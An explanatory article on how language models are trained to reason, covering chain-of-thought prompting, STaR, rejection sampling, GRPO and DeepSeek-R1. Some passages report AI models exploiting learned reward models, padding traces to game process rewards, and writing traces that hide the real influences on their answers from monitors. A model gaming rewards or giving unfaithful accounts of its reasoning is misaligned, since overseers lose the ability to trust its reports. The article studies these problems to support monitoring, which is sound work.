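# Optimising chain-of-thought reasoning in language models: methods, objectives and what the traces still reveal

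## What is being optimised when a language model is trained to reason?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On many hard questions, it answers correctly more often if it writes out some working first. Researchers call the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer a chain of thought, or *trace*. At first, people got traces by asking for them. From 2024 on, developers also used large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to produce models that write long traces without being asked. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples.

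Much of this training rewards only the final answer, because a program can check an answer far more easily than an argument. Training also changes the reasoning trace, even though nobody grades it, and a correct answer can follow bad reasoning.

### From worked examples to reasoning models

Chain-of-thought reasoning became well known through a prompting method that involved no training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each new question. Each example included a few lines of reasoning before the answer, and the model then answered the new question in the same way. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, this more than doubled the share of right answers from the largest GPT and PaLM models. Nye and colleagues had earlier used "scratchpads", which the survey *Towards Reasoning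 in Large Language Models* (2022) describes as intermediate computations written out mainly for problems about programs.

In early work, Wei and colleagues found that the gains from chain-of-thought prompting depended on the problem and the size of the model. Performance on single-step problems improved little or fell slightly. Models well below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical traces and did worse than they did without them.

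The gains from reasoning are still uneven in newer models. On *AstroAlertBench* (2026), where models sort astronomical observations into five classes, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model each gained 7 to 12 percentage points with reasoning switched on. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model showed no significant change, and a 4-billion-parameter one did clearly worse. *WearableQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about data from wearable health devices, reports gains of up to 27 points for Claude Opus 4.6 but an average of only 2 to 3 points for open-weight models. On the character-level tasks of *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B, given one example, scored 0.819 with a reasoning trace and 0.899 without.

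### Why writing the steps down can help

Wei and colleagues tried to isolate which feature of the reasoning trace improved scores. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which added tokens without content. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as no trace, so for those models the benefit came from writing meaningful steps before the answer.

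The design of the transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, also gives a reason to expect written reasoning to help. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, so a single pass can carry out only a limited number of steps that must happen one after another. Writing down an intermediate result gets round this limit because the result becomes input to every later pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likens each written token to "a kind of recurrent state".

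In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. Without a trace, such a transformer can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, those that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers however long the input. With T written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can compute, provided the size of its internal vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, a trace extends what a transformer can compute only slightly if its length grows with the logarithm of the input length, but considerably if it grows in proportion to the input.

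Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each stage depends on the result of the one before. A few layers were enough with traces, but without them the networks needed many layers or failed outright.

The theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. They do not guarantee that training will find that setting, or show that any particular trace contributes to the computation. A large model may be able to solve a problem with two short stages in a single pass, in which case it can write the stages down without needing them to reach the answer.

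### The general objective

Take just such a problem: pens cost 2 pounds for 3, so what do 12 cost? Call the question x. The model samples a trace z, for instance "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × 2 = 8", and then, with x and z together as its input, samples an answer y, here 8. The *policy*, written π, is the model seen as a probability distribution over the traces and answers it may write:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

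Each factor is a product of next-token probabilities. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes this in reinforcement learning terms, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A *rollout* is one sampled trace together with its answer. A hundred attempts at the pens question give a hundred rollouts, which will not all be alike because sampling is random.

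A reward R(x, z, y) assigns a number to each rollout. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the average:

J(π) = E[ R(x, z, y) ]

The expectation is over the training questions x and the traces and answers that the model itself samples. This sampling distinguishes the objective from ordinary pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Training makes whatever working the model produces more likely if it scores well, with no reference trace to copy.

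So the behaviour that training encourages depends on R, and four ways of reaching the answer 8 show how much is left open:

- Trace A: "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs, 4 × 2 = 8." The model gets its answer from this calculation.
- Trace B: "12 − 3 = 9, 9 − 1 = 8." The model takes its answer from the last line, which is right by luck.
- Trace C: the same words as trace A, but the model had already settled on 8 before it wrote them.
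- Trace D: the calculation of trace A spread over forty correct lines, with the price of one pen, the price of six, and several checks of the total.

### Four places to attach a reward

The simplest kind of reward, an *outcome reward*, depends only on the answer, y. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) uses the standard version, in which R is 1 if y matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The program or model that checks the answer is called the *verifier*. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists exact matching, unit tests for code, proof checkers and learned reward models among the options. Most current training on checked answers uses GRPO, an algorithm that compares rollouts for the same question.

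All four pen traces earn a reward of 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 rollouts look like trace A, 10 look like trace B and 40 end in a wrong answer, so J for this question is 0.6. J rises to 1 whether training turns the 40 failures into copies of trace A or copies of trace B. Other questions can count against trace B's recipe, which gives 11 for 15 pens when the right answer is 10. A varied set of questions can therefore discourage some bad reasoning that the reward on one question misses, though it can do little about a bad step that happens not to affect the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares traces under this kind of training to a network's internal activations, because nobody supervises either directly and optimisation shapes both through their contribution to a rewarded answer.

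Training can also reward individual steps of the trace. In Bista's formula for these *process rewards*, the total is the sum of the step scores. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are hard to cheat when the verifier is sound, but don't show which step helped. It adds that process rewards do show this, but usually come from a learned model, which can be biased or badly calibrated.

A good step checker would mark trace B down because nothing in the question calls for subtraction. A checker that only recomputed the equations would pass both lines, since 12 − 3 is 9 and 9 − 1 is 8. Giving one point per correct step would over-reward trace D, which would earn 40 points while trace A earned 2. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes this as a known way to exploit process rewards, in which the model pads its trace with correct but irrelevant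 steps.

Training can also optimise the form of the trace. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a common layout, with the reasoning between two markers and the answer in a box where a program can find it. Developers can reward a model for keeping to a layout, and *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists formatting, correctness and step quality among the things a reward may target. Developers can also penalise length, which would put trace D below trace A but would not separate trace A from trace B, because they are equally short.

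The remaining property is the relation between trace and answer. Trace C is the hard case because it has the same words and the same answer as trace A, so any reward computed from x, z and y alone must score the two equally, however good the grader is. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as changing "4 packs" to "5 packs" in the trace and letting the model answer again. If the answer changes to 10, the model was using the calculation; if it stays at 8, the model probably was not. A reward can use such a test, but it must then be computed from the policy as well as the text.

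### Five properties of a rollout

*Accuracy* is whether the answer is right, and *validity* is whether the steps of the trace are correct and follow from one another. The two can go together in practice. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found that 48 were valid. The other two reached the right answer by coincidence, as trace B did. This small sample from a 2022 model that was imitating worked examples is weak evidence about models that developers have since trained heavily on the answer alone.

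*Causal dependence* is whether changing the content of the trace would change the answer. Trace C lacks it, and similar traces do occur in practice. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the eventual answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activations partway through a trace. On MMLU, a benchmark made up largely of recall questions, the probes could often predict the answer long before a second model reading the text could. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of the probes and the second model rose at much more similar rates, which suggests that the reasoning was real on those questions. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy.

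*Faithfulness* is whether the trace reflects what actually produced the answer. *Monitorability* is how well an observer, human or machine, can detect a given property of the model's behaviour by reading its trace. In the pens example, that property is which calculation led to 8.

| | Accurate | Valid | Answer depends on trace | Faithful | Monitorable for the calculation used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
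| Trace A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Trace B | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Trace C | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Trace D | yes | yes | yes, but many lines are spare | yes | with more effort |

The reasoning in trace B is bad, but the model used it, so a reader who sees it learns that the model cannot do the problem. Trace C is more misleading than trace B, though every line of it is true. Trace D complicates the test for dependence. If it reaches 8 by three routes, spoiling one of them may not change the answer, even though the model relies on the trace as a whole.

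A model that depends on its trace to reach an answer may still not reveal its reasons there. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists dependence and faithfulness as separate conditions for successful monitoring, and an experiment now supports this distinction. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to make difficult medical diagnoses. They counted a trace as necessary if the model gave the same diagnosis less than 1% of the time without one. Among correct responses with a necessary trace, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

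Bürger and colleagues explain how an answer can depend on the trace even when the effect of one input does not go through it. A model may need to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but then take the patient's age into account in a single pass, without using the trace. Their figures are estimates across many responses, and the four models they tested come from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, so the rates may not carry over to the largest systems. The same thing could still happen in those systems, because the mechanism is not specific to the models tested.

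Monitorability is also distinct from faithfulness, which is why *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats them separately. An observer of trace C can predict the answer perfectly and still be wrong about where it came from. Conversely, a trace in a private code could record the model's reasoning exactly and be useless to anyone reading it. Length can also make a trace harder to monitor. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the models it examined write hundreds to more than a thousand steps with their reasoning mode on, against dozens to a hundred or so with it off, and the steps that matter to the outcome are rarer in the long traces. In trace D, for example, a monitor has to find the one division that affected the answer among forty true statements.

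## What does a model learn from traces kept because they reached the right answer?

The simplest way to use an outcome reward is to sample traces from a model, discard those that end in a wrong answer, and train the model to reproduce the rest. The last step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict each token of a fixed set of texts. Researchers can then repeat the cycle with the improved model. Traces are selected only by their answers and nobody has to read them, so what the model learns about reasoning depends on which traces reach the right answer.

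### Sample, filter, fine-tune

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran this loop on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They started with a large set of questions and answers and a few worked examples. In each round, GPT-J wrote one trace and one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next token. They kept the traces that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned on them, and used the resulting model for the next round. To limit overfitting, they started each round's fine-tuning from the original GPT-J.

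On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the loop raised accuracy from 36.6% with prompting alone to 68.8%. GPT-J fine-tuned to answer without a trace reached 60.0%. On GSM8K, the loop reached 10.1%, against 5.8% for direct answers. Current models score far higher, but these results showed that a model could improve by training on its own traces, with very little human-written reasoning to copy.

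Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled much more heavily but ran only one round. In their method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model already trained on human-written solutions generated 100 traces for every GSM8K training question. They dropped any trace with a wrong answer or an arithmetic error, then kept one trace for each distinct list of equations. Training on the enlarged set raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%.

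The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model gained nothing (54.6% before, 54.5% after), although it produced more right answers than the smaller models. About 89 of its 100 traces per question were correct, but the correct traces for a question contained, on average, fewer than three distinct lists of equations, compared with more than five for the 7-billion-parameter model. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the number of different solutions matters more than the number of correct samples.

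ReST-EM, described by Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) in *Beyond Human Data*, repeats the loop with Google's larger PaLM 2 models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per question and kept at most 10 correct ones. Test accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points, and PaLM 2-L reached 41.9% in the third round. A single round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%, so some of the benefit came from sampling again with a better model. On APPS, a smaller set of programming problems, a second round worsened test results even as training results kept improving.

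Of the 100 invented rollouts for the pens question in the previous section, the filter keeps the 50 that divide the pens into packs (trace A) and the 10 that subtract their way to 8 by luck (trace B). It removes the wrong answers but leaves the ratio of sound to lucky traces at five to one. A model that learned to reproduce this mix exactly would always answer the question correctly, but it would use the lucky subtraction 17% of the time, up from 10%. A second round of sampling and filtering would change nothing, because every trace would pass.

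Real fine-tuning is less exact, and training on other questions still makes the reasoning in trace B less likely. Yuan and colleagues' arithmetic check would not remove trace B, because both of its subtractions are correct. Removing duplicates would even increase trace B's share of the traces for this question, because keeping one copy of each list of equations gives traces A and B equal shares.

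### Showing the model the answer

A question that the model never gets right adds nothing to the training set, so the loop eventually stalls. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with a step they called *rationalisation*. For each question that GPT-J had got wrong, they marked the right option in the prompt and asked for a trace leading to it. They then removed the mark and added the trace to the training set, as if GPT-J had found it unaided.

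Rationalisation raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%, about level with a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times larger. In experiments on adding long numbers, it let the model learn several lengths at once instead of one after another. It made little difference on GSM8K (10.7% with it, 10.1% without), where rationalised traces made up only 0.5% of the data.

Rationalisation, in which the model sees the answer before writing the trace, weakens the filter. A right answer is normally some evidence of good reasoning, because bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong one. But a model that has seen the answer can reach it even if its reasoning is bad. Zelikman and colleagues give an example from runs in which they had left some hints in the training data. The question was where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport,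 then concluded that the answer was the train station, which was the marked option.

Later groups had the same problem. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that rationalisation substantially increased the number of solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning, and they left it out of ReST-EM. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, trained a separate "guide" model to write traces when given the answer. In some runs the traces shrank until they were empty. When careful tuning prevented this, the guide wrote what a model without the answer would have written, including the mistakes, and then added the right answer at the end.

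Phan and colleagues measured this in one run by comparing the guide's text with that of a model that had not seen the answer, on a scale where zero means identical probabilities. The difference was about 0.61 before the final-answer section began and about 42.5 within it. The guide had learned to copy the answer and showed almost no sign of working backwards from it. Phan and colleagues tried and rejected this method, so the figures do not measure how often STaR's simpler prompting had the same effect. They do show that a model can satisfy the filter even when the answer has little or no influence on its reasoning.

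### The objective behind the filter

There is still a good theoretical reason to want traces that take the answer into account. Phan and colleagues treat the trace as a *latent variable*, meaning something that the training data do not record but that helped to produce what they do record. The dataset has questions x and right answers y, and any number of traces z could connect them. The probability of the right answer adds up all of these routes, and training tries to raise its logarithm:

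log p(y | x) = log Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | z, x)

The policy is the product of two factors, the probability of the trace and the probability of the answer given the trace. Phan and colleagues mostly assume that the answer can be read from the end of the trace, which makes the second factor either 1 or 0.

To improve the model, training needs the gradient, written ∇, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the objective fastest. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of what is inside it, divided by what is inside it. The gradient of p(z | x) can also be written as p(z | x) · ∇ log p(z | x). Putting these together gives:

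∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z [ p(z | x) · p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) ] · ∇ log p(z | x)

By Bayes' rule, the bracket is the *posterior* p(z | x, y), the probability that the model wrote trace z given that it reached the right answer. Training should therefore make each trace more likely in proportion to its posterior probability. In the pens example, this probability is 0.50 / 0.60, or 83%, for trace A, 17% for trace B, and zero for the wrong traces.

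The filter produced these proportions because sampling traces and keeping those that reach the right answer is a way of sampling from the posterior. Singh and colleagues describe ReST-EM this way. The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between estimating the missing variable and refitting the model. An ideal form of rationalisation would also sample from the posterior, only faster. It would still return trace B one time in six, because the posterior depends on how likely the model was to write a trace and whether the answer is right, not on whether the reasoning is sound. A model that has merely seen the answer in its prompt samples from a different distribution, which may contain far more bad reasoning.

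Filtering is an inefficient way to sample from the posterior on hard questions. If the model solves a question one time in a thousand, it needs a thousand attempts on average for each usable trace. Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, stores one trace per question and replaces it whenever a new attempt succeeds, so hard questions stay in the training set between successes. A refinement of TRICE also uses failed attempts, training the model to make them less likely.

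Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, adjusting a learned prompt instead of the model's weights. Across 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, TRICE averaged 72.8%, against 62.0% for STaR and 64.6% for plain rejection sampling. On GSM8K, TRICE scored 74.7% and STaR 53.5%, but rejection sampling scored highest, at 77.9%. The case for TRICE over rejection sampling is therefore mixed, though both beat STaR in these tests. They did not formally evaluate the quality of the reasoning.

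### How much a hard question counts

Expected correctness, the objective in the previous section, uses p(y | x), while TRICE uses its logarithm. Both are highest when the model always answers correctly, but the logarithm gives more weight to improvements on questions the model usually gets wrong. Raising a question's success rate from 10% to 11% adds 0.01 to expected correctness, as does raising it from 90% to 91%. The logarithm rises by about 0.095 in the first case and 0.011 in the second.

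The log objective multiplies a question's weight by 1/p, where p is the model's current success rate on it. A question that the model solves 10% of the time gets a weight of 10, and one that it solves 90% of the time gets 1.1. Expected correctness gives both a weight of 1. Phan and colleagues think this difference explains why STaR tends to stop learning from hard questions. By the end of training on GSM8K, STaR could produce a trace with the right answer for 80.2% of the training questions, compared with 98.8% for TRICE.

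Whether a filtering method follows expected correctness or the log objective depends on how it weights the traces it keeps. With 32 samples per question, a question the model answers correctly 90% of the time yields about 29 correct traces, and one it answers correctly 10% of the time yields about 3. Training on all these traces equally follows expected correctness, at least at the start of a round. Giving each question the same total weight follows the log objective. Singh and colleagues' limit of 10 traces per question falls between the two, because it reduces the ratio from about 29:3 to about 10:3.

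*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) makes this connection for a wider family of algorithms. Simple policy-gradient training, which adjusts the model after each batch of rewarded samples, maximises the probability of a correct answer, while rejection sampling comes close to maximising the logarithm of that probability. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea through a small change to standard training. For each question, it divides the summed gradients of the successful rollouts by the number of successes instead of the number of rollouts.

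A finite sample can only approximate the log objective, since a question with no successes still contributes nothing. With N rollouts, the weight on a question is (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p on average. This comes close to 1/p only if N is large enough to make at least one success likely:

| Success rate | Expected correctness | Average over successes, 16 rollouts | Log objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 14.9 | 100 |
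| 10% | 1 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares this method with GRPO on Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematical problems. The method matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. It also did better on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. In seven of eight settings, it improved pass@k over the original model, whereas GRPO lowered it at large k.

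*ANCORA* (2026) uses the same weighting in another training system, but its early exploratory runs showed no large or consistent difference in final performance between that weighting and GRPO's usual one. Those runs were not a controlled comparison, so they are weaker evidence than the Qwen3 experiments, but they are a reason not to assume that the gains will carry over to every setting.

Giving hard questions extra weight may also make the model's reasoning traces worse. If the model can only guess at a five-way multiple-choice question, it will be right 20% of the time, the log objective will give the question a weight of 5, and every trace that passes the filter will have reached the right answer by luck. Zelikman and colleagues list as a limitation of STaR that tasks with a high chance of a correct guess yield many poor traces. The log objective would make such questions count for more.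 The Qwen3 results don't show whether the traces get worse, because they measure whether the answers are right, not whether the reasoning is.

### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

The methods described so far all need a way to decide whether the model's answer is right. Many tasks have a reference answer but no reliable way to compare another answer with it. For example, two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common. Several methods avoid this comparison by having the model write only a trace. The training program places the reference answer y* after the trace, and the reward depends on the probability that the model assigns to y*.

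VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), uses this probability as the reward. Suppose that after a certain trace the model would give the correct answer, 8, with probability 0.7. An exact-match verifier would give a reward of 1 on seven attempts out of ten and 0 on the others, while VeriFree gives 0.7 every time. The average reward is the same as long as there is only one correct answer. Training then makes high-reward traces more likely and, through a second term in the gradient, makes the reference answer more likely after those traces.

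Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, apply the same idea to the log objective. The logarithm of an average over traces is hard to estimate from samples, so they use Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of the logarithms can never be larger:

log E_z[ p(y* | x, z) ] ≥ E_z[ log p(y* | x, z) ]

The right-hand side is easy to estimate, and raising it raises a lower bound on the true objective, but the gap between the two sides can be wide. If half the traces give the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the left-hand side is −0.69 and the right-hand side is −1.20. A single bad trace can also lower the right-hand side a great deal, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Tang and colleagues narrow the gap by averaging the probabilities over several traces before taking the logarithm.

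They call the method JEPO and compared it on MATH, using Llama 3.1 models, with reinforcement learning that had a good automatic answer checker. The version of JEPO that uses several traces reached similar test accuracy but did worse on the training questions. On mathematical proofs, where no such checker was available, models trained with JEPO gave the reference proofs a higher likelihood than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. That is close to what JEPO trains for, so the result does not establish that the model could write correct proofs of its own more often.

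Long answers are also difficult to score by probability, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities and one unlikely token can dominate it. *RLPR* (2025) gives the example of an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times larger but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR therefore uses the mean token probability as the reward.

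According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), this reward agrees with human judgements on general questions better than the alternatives. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranks the right one higher about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model acting as verifier and 61% for a rule-based verifier. The review adds that rewards of this kind still score correct answers too low when they are worded differently. Tang and colleagues also concede that reinforcement learning has the advantage where a good verifier exists, because the verifier can accept many forms of an answer, while JEPO is tied to one.

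These methods extend training to more kinds of question, but they don't make the filter any more sensitive to reasoning. A trace that ends with "so the total is 8" makes the answer 8 very likely, whether it reached 8 by division or by a subtraction that happened to give the right number. The reward also doesn't distinguish trace A from trace C, in which the model had settled on 8 before writing anything. If the model would answer 8 after any trace, every trace gets the same reward, so training doesn't favour traces that contribute to the answer.

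### Learning from another model's traces

A model can also learn from another model's traces. In *distillation*, a student model is fine-tuned on the output of a teacher, which is usually larger. Singh and colleagues trained the smaller PaLM 2-S on PaLM 2-L's solutions to about 5,000 MATH questions. With one solution per question, PaLM 2-S did better than after training on human-written solutions, even though the human-written set covered more questions. With several solutions per question, it also did better than after ReST-EM on its own traces.

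A teacher can be useful without being stronger than the student. Yuan and colleagues pooled the correct traces of several LLaMA models. LLaMA-7B scored 49.3% after training on the pool, compared with 41.7% after training on its own traces alone. Adding traces from the 33-billion-parameter model made almost no difference. This fits their earlier finding about variety, since that model's traces mostly repeated one another.

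It is less clear why training on model-written traces should work better than training on human-written ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that model-written traces are closer to what the student would write anyway. Phan and colleagues offer a related explanation for why TRICE scored 74.7% on GSM8K while training on human-written traces scored 58.6%. They suggest that because fine-tuning trains the student to match every token, and most of the information in a written solution is about its author's phrasing, the student may spend much of its training on style. Both explanations are plausible, but neither group tested its own directly.

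If much of what a student learns is style, unsound reasoning in the traces might do little harm, but the evidence is divided. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied traces from GPT-J, more of them reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and training on them consistently gave worse models. On addition problems, the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Phan and colleagues also saw right answers reached for wrong reasons, but these did not seem to prevent improvement on most tasks. They suggest that their stronger starting model wrote more good traces from the beginning. Neither group varied the share of bad traces while holding everything else fixed, so we cannot tell from their results how large that share can be before the student's accuracy falls.

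## How does reinforcement learning on checked answers work?

Rejection sampling trains the model only on rollouts that reach the right answer, usually in a few large rounds. Reinforcement learning also uses rollouts that reach a wrong answer, and it updates the model after every batch, so the training data stay close to what the current model would write. When the reward comes from a verifier that checks the answer, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

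### The policy gradient

A verifier reports whether an answer is right, which gives no hint about how to change the model's weights. The *policy gradient* supplies a direction. The model writes some rollouts, and training makes each one more or less likely according to how its reward compares with a baseline, b:

∇J(π) = E[ (R(x, z, y) − b) · ∇ log π(z, y | x) ]

The last factor is the change in the weights that would make that rollout more likely. The difference R − b is the rollout's *advantage*, or how much better it did than expected. Subtracting the baseline b doesn't change the average direction of the update, because probabilities must add up to one and so the effect of subtracting the same amount for every rollout cancels out on average. But it does make an estimate from a limited number of rollouts less noisy.

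With a baseline of b = 0, wrong rollouts have no effect. Each update is then a small fine-tuning step on the correct traces, which is the filter from the previous section applied continuously. In the pens example, 60 of the 100 invented rollouts were correct, so 0.6 is a natural baseline. With that baseline, correct rollouts have an advantage of 0.4 and become more likely, while wrong ones have an advantage of −0.6 and become less likely.

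Sampling from the latest version of the model also matters. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on right answers. Sampling answers from the model as it trained worked no better at first than sampling them from the starting model, but it gave clearly better results later.

### GRPO, one step at a time

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the average reward of several attempts at the same question as its baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), instead gets its baseline from a "value model", a second model that predicts the reward from an unfinished trace. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. Predicting the reward is also hard when traces are long, because the policy may later contradict or revise what it has written.

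Suppose the model makes eight attempts and the verifier accepts two. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation, σ, of 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

A = (R − mean) / σ

Each right rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

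Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a rollout makes a mistake at token 500, recovers at token 900 and reaches the right answer, training makes the mistake more likely along with everything else. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the *credit assignment problem*, because one reward for the whole rollout cannot show what each token contributed. Training on many rollouts helps to some extent, since a habit that appears mostly in rollouts with wrong answers becomes less likely overall.

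GRPO then limits how far one batch can move the model. For efficiency, trainers often sample many rollouts at once and update the model several times on them, so by the later updates the policy is no longer the one that wrote the text. GRPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. Each token contributes

min[ ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ]

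where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token in a right rollout stops getting any push once its probability has risen by 20%. A token in a wrong rollout stops getting one once its probability has fallen by 20%.

Finally, GRPO subtracts a penalty for drifting from a *reference model*, usually an earlier copy of the policy. The penalty is β times an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

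In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, the first update on a question points from the average wrong rollout towards the average right one, multiplied by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two right answers out of eight, σ is 0.433. It rises to a maximum of 0.5 when four are right, and it is zero when all eight are right or all eight are wrong, because there are then no right and wrong rollouts to compare.

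GRPO's main advantage over PPO seems to be convenience. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, compares the two on mathematical problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's parameters was left at its usual default. After tuning, PPO came close to GRPO, but it still needed the extra model.

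### What happened when DeepSeek rewarded only the answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning first, which makes it the cleaner experiment. The reward gave equal weight to getting the right answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. A program checked each answer by matching it to a reference or, for code, by running tests.

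DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these tasks because, in its experience, a policy learns to exploit such a model during long training runs. In an example from the Nature supplement, the reward from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Current frontier models are much stronger, so these figures are useful now for showing how much one training run changed one model.

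The traces also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favour length. By DeepSeek's count, reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model had taught itself to reflect, but longer traces have room for more of every word, and writing "wait" does not show that the model reconsidered anything.

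DeepSeek's results also depended on the starting model. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek reports that early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gains on AIME, and that these models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Size was probably not the only reason, because Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after the same kind of training, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary instruction training.

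R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable, conversational traces.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, which included reasoning traces selected by rejection sampling as well as other kinds of text.
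4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests together, using learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model seemed to exploit them when they were used for longer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), such rewards were feasible at that point only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

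| Score (%) | R1-Zero | R1, stage 1 | R1, stage 2 | R1, stage 3 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

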